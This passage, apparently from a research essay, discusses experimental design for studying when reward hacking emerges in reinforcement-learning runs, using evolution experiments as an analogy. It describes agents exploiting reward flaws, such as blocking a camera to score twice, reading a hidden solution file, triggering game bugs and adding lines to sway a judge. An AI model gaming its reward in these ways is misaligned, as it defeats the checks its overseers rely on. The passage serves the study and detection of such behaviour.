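Even a clear result would describe only one run. Suppose the team had trained 12 runs and the other 11 never developed the exploit. The chance of developing it may have risen in all 12 as the model got generally better at the task, with luck deciding which run found it. Or the chance may have risen only in the successful run, because of something that happened there. Replays from the four checkpoints can't distinguish these explanations, for the same reason that replays of one *E. coli* population could not show whether the other 11 had also become potentiated.

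To find out, the team can start branches from step 200 of the other 11 runs. If around 40% of those branches develop the exploit, the successful run was no more likely to develop it than the others were. A rate of around 5% would suggest that the successful run's earlier history raised its chances. The rate could also be high in a few of the runs and low in the rest. That would not be surprising, since a run with a 40% chance of developing the exploit fails to do so 60% of the time. Among ten failed populations in Avida, Ferguson found one that had also had a high chance of success.

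A mixed result would be the most useful for finding a cause. The team could look for something the high-rate runs had in common, such as a group of problems that appeared early or a type of response that earned rewards, and check whether it was missing from the others. With only one successful run to study, almost anything unusual about it would seem like a possible cause.

If the budget allows only 55 more branches, the team will learn more from five branches of each of the 11 runs than from 55 branches of one run. Five branches give a poor estimate for any single run, but the aim is to measure how much the runs differ.

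### When a count of zero means little

A run may show no exploits because the agent has hardly learned anything. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies a training method called MONA, in which the agent plans only a short way ahead and an overseer that looks further ahead rates its actions. The agent moves boxes around a small grid monitored by a camera, and it can exploit a flaw in the reward by blocking the camera and scoring twice. In the original experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning produced this exploit 91.5% of the time. MONA with a perfect overseer never produced it, and the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

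Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best run had no exploits either, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one seed. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to exploit the reward. The learned overseer may have prevented the exploit, or the agent may never have become capable of it.

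Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same small number of steps would be the right control. If the exploit doesn't appear there either, its absence under MONA isn't evidence that MONA prevented it. Reporting how well the agent does the intended task, as Heath did, can also show readers that the agent may have learned too little to find the exploit. The length of the run matters even when the agent is learning well. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), exploits emerged between episodes 200 and 800, so a team that stopped at episode 200 would have missed most of them.

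A study can also count zero exploits because its detector missed them. Exploits can have weak early forms that are easy to miss, as the citrate trait did. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes language models playing games that contained planted flaws. Models that read a hidden file with the solution reliably won more often. Some also triggered bugs in a game's logic but didn't turn them into wins. A team that looked only for unusually high rewards would miss these attempts, though such a model might need only a little more training to win by using the bugs.

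Strict detectors have the same drawback. The rules that Lyu and colleagues wrote for their 14 patterns count a response only if the pattern dominates it, so they exclude any response with real mathematical work. With this restriction, the rules flagged none of 12,500 genuine solutions. But they would also miss a response that mixed honest work with a line meant to sway the judge, which could be how some exploits begin. Researchers can record attempts and successful exploits separately, and save the responses. Once they know what the finished exploit looks like, they can search earlier responses for weaker versions, as Blount's team searched frozen samples for the first citrate users.

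### Runs that differ with the same seed

Runs with the same seed can still have different outcomes. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can change one word of a response and everything that follows. O'Keeffe found that parallel training on ordinary processors also varied. Repeating six runs with the same seeds and settings changed accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on average and by 25.3 at worst. Heath's notes describe the same problem in two standard software packages. When Chang and colleagues repeated a whole pretraining run with its original seed, the resulting models resembled the originals only slightly more than models with a different seed did (a correlation of 0.844, against 0.814).

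Some of the variation between runs may come from the test rather than from training. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes a robot arm whose software was tested twice on the same ten arrangements of objects. The number of successes differed by two out of ten on average, although the software had not changed. If branches from one checkpoint seem to end differently, it is worth retesting each finished model before looking for a cause in training.

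This unpredictability also affects when to save checkpoints. Ferguson and Lalejini could save theirs afterwards, because rerunning a seed reproduced the same evolution exactly. Researchers who train large models usually can't count on reproducing a run exactly, so they have to save full checkpoints during every run, including those that seem uneventful.
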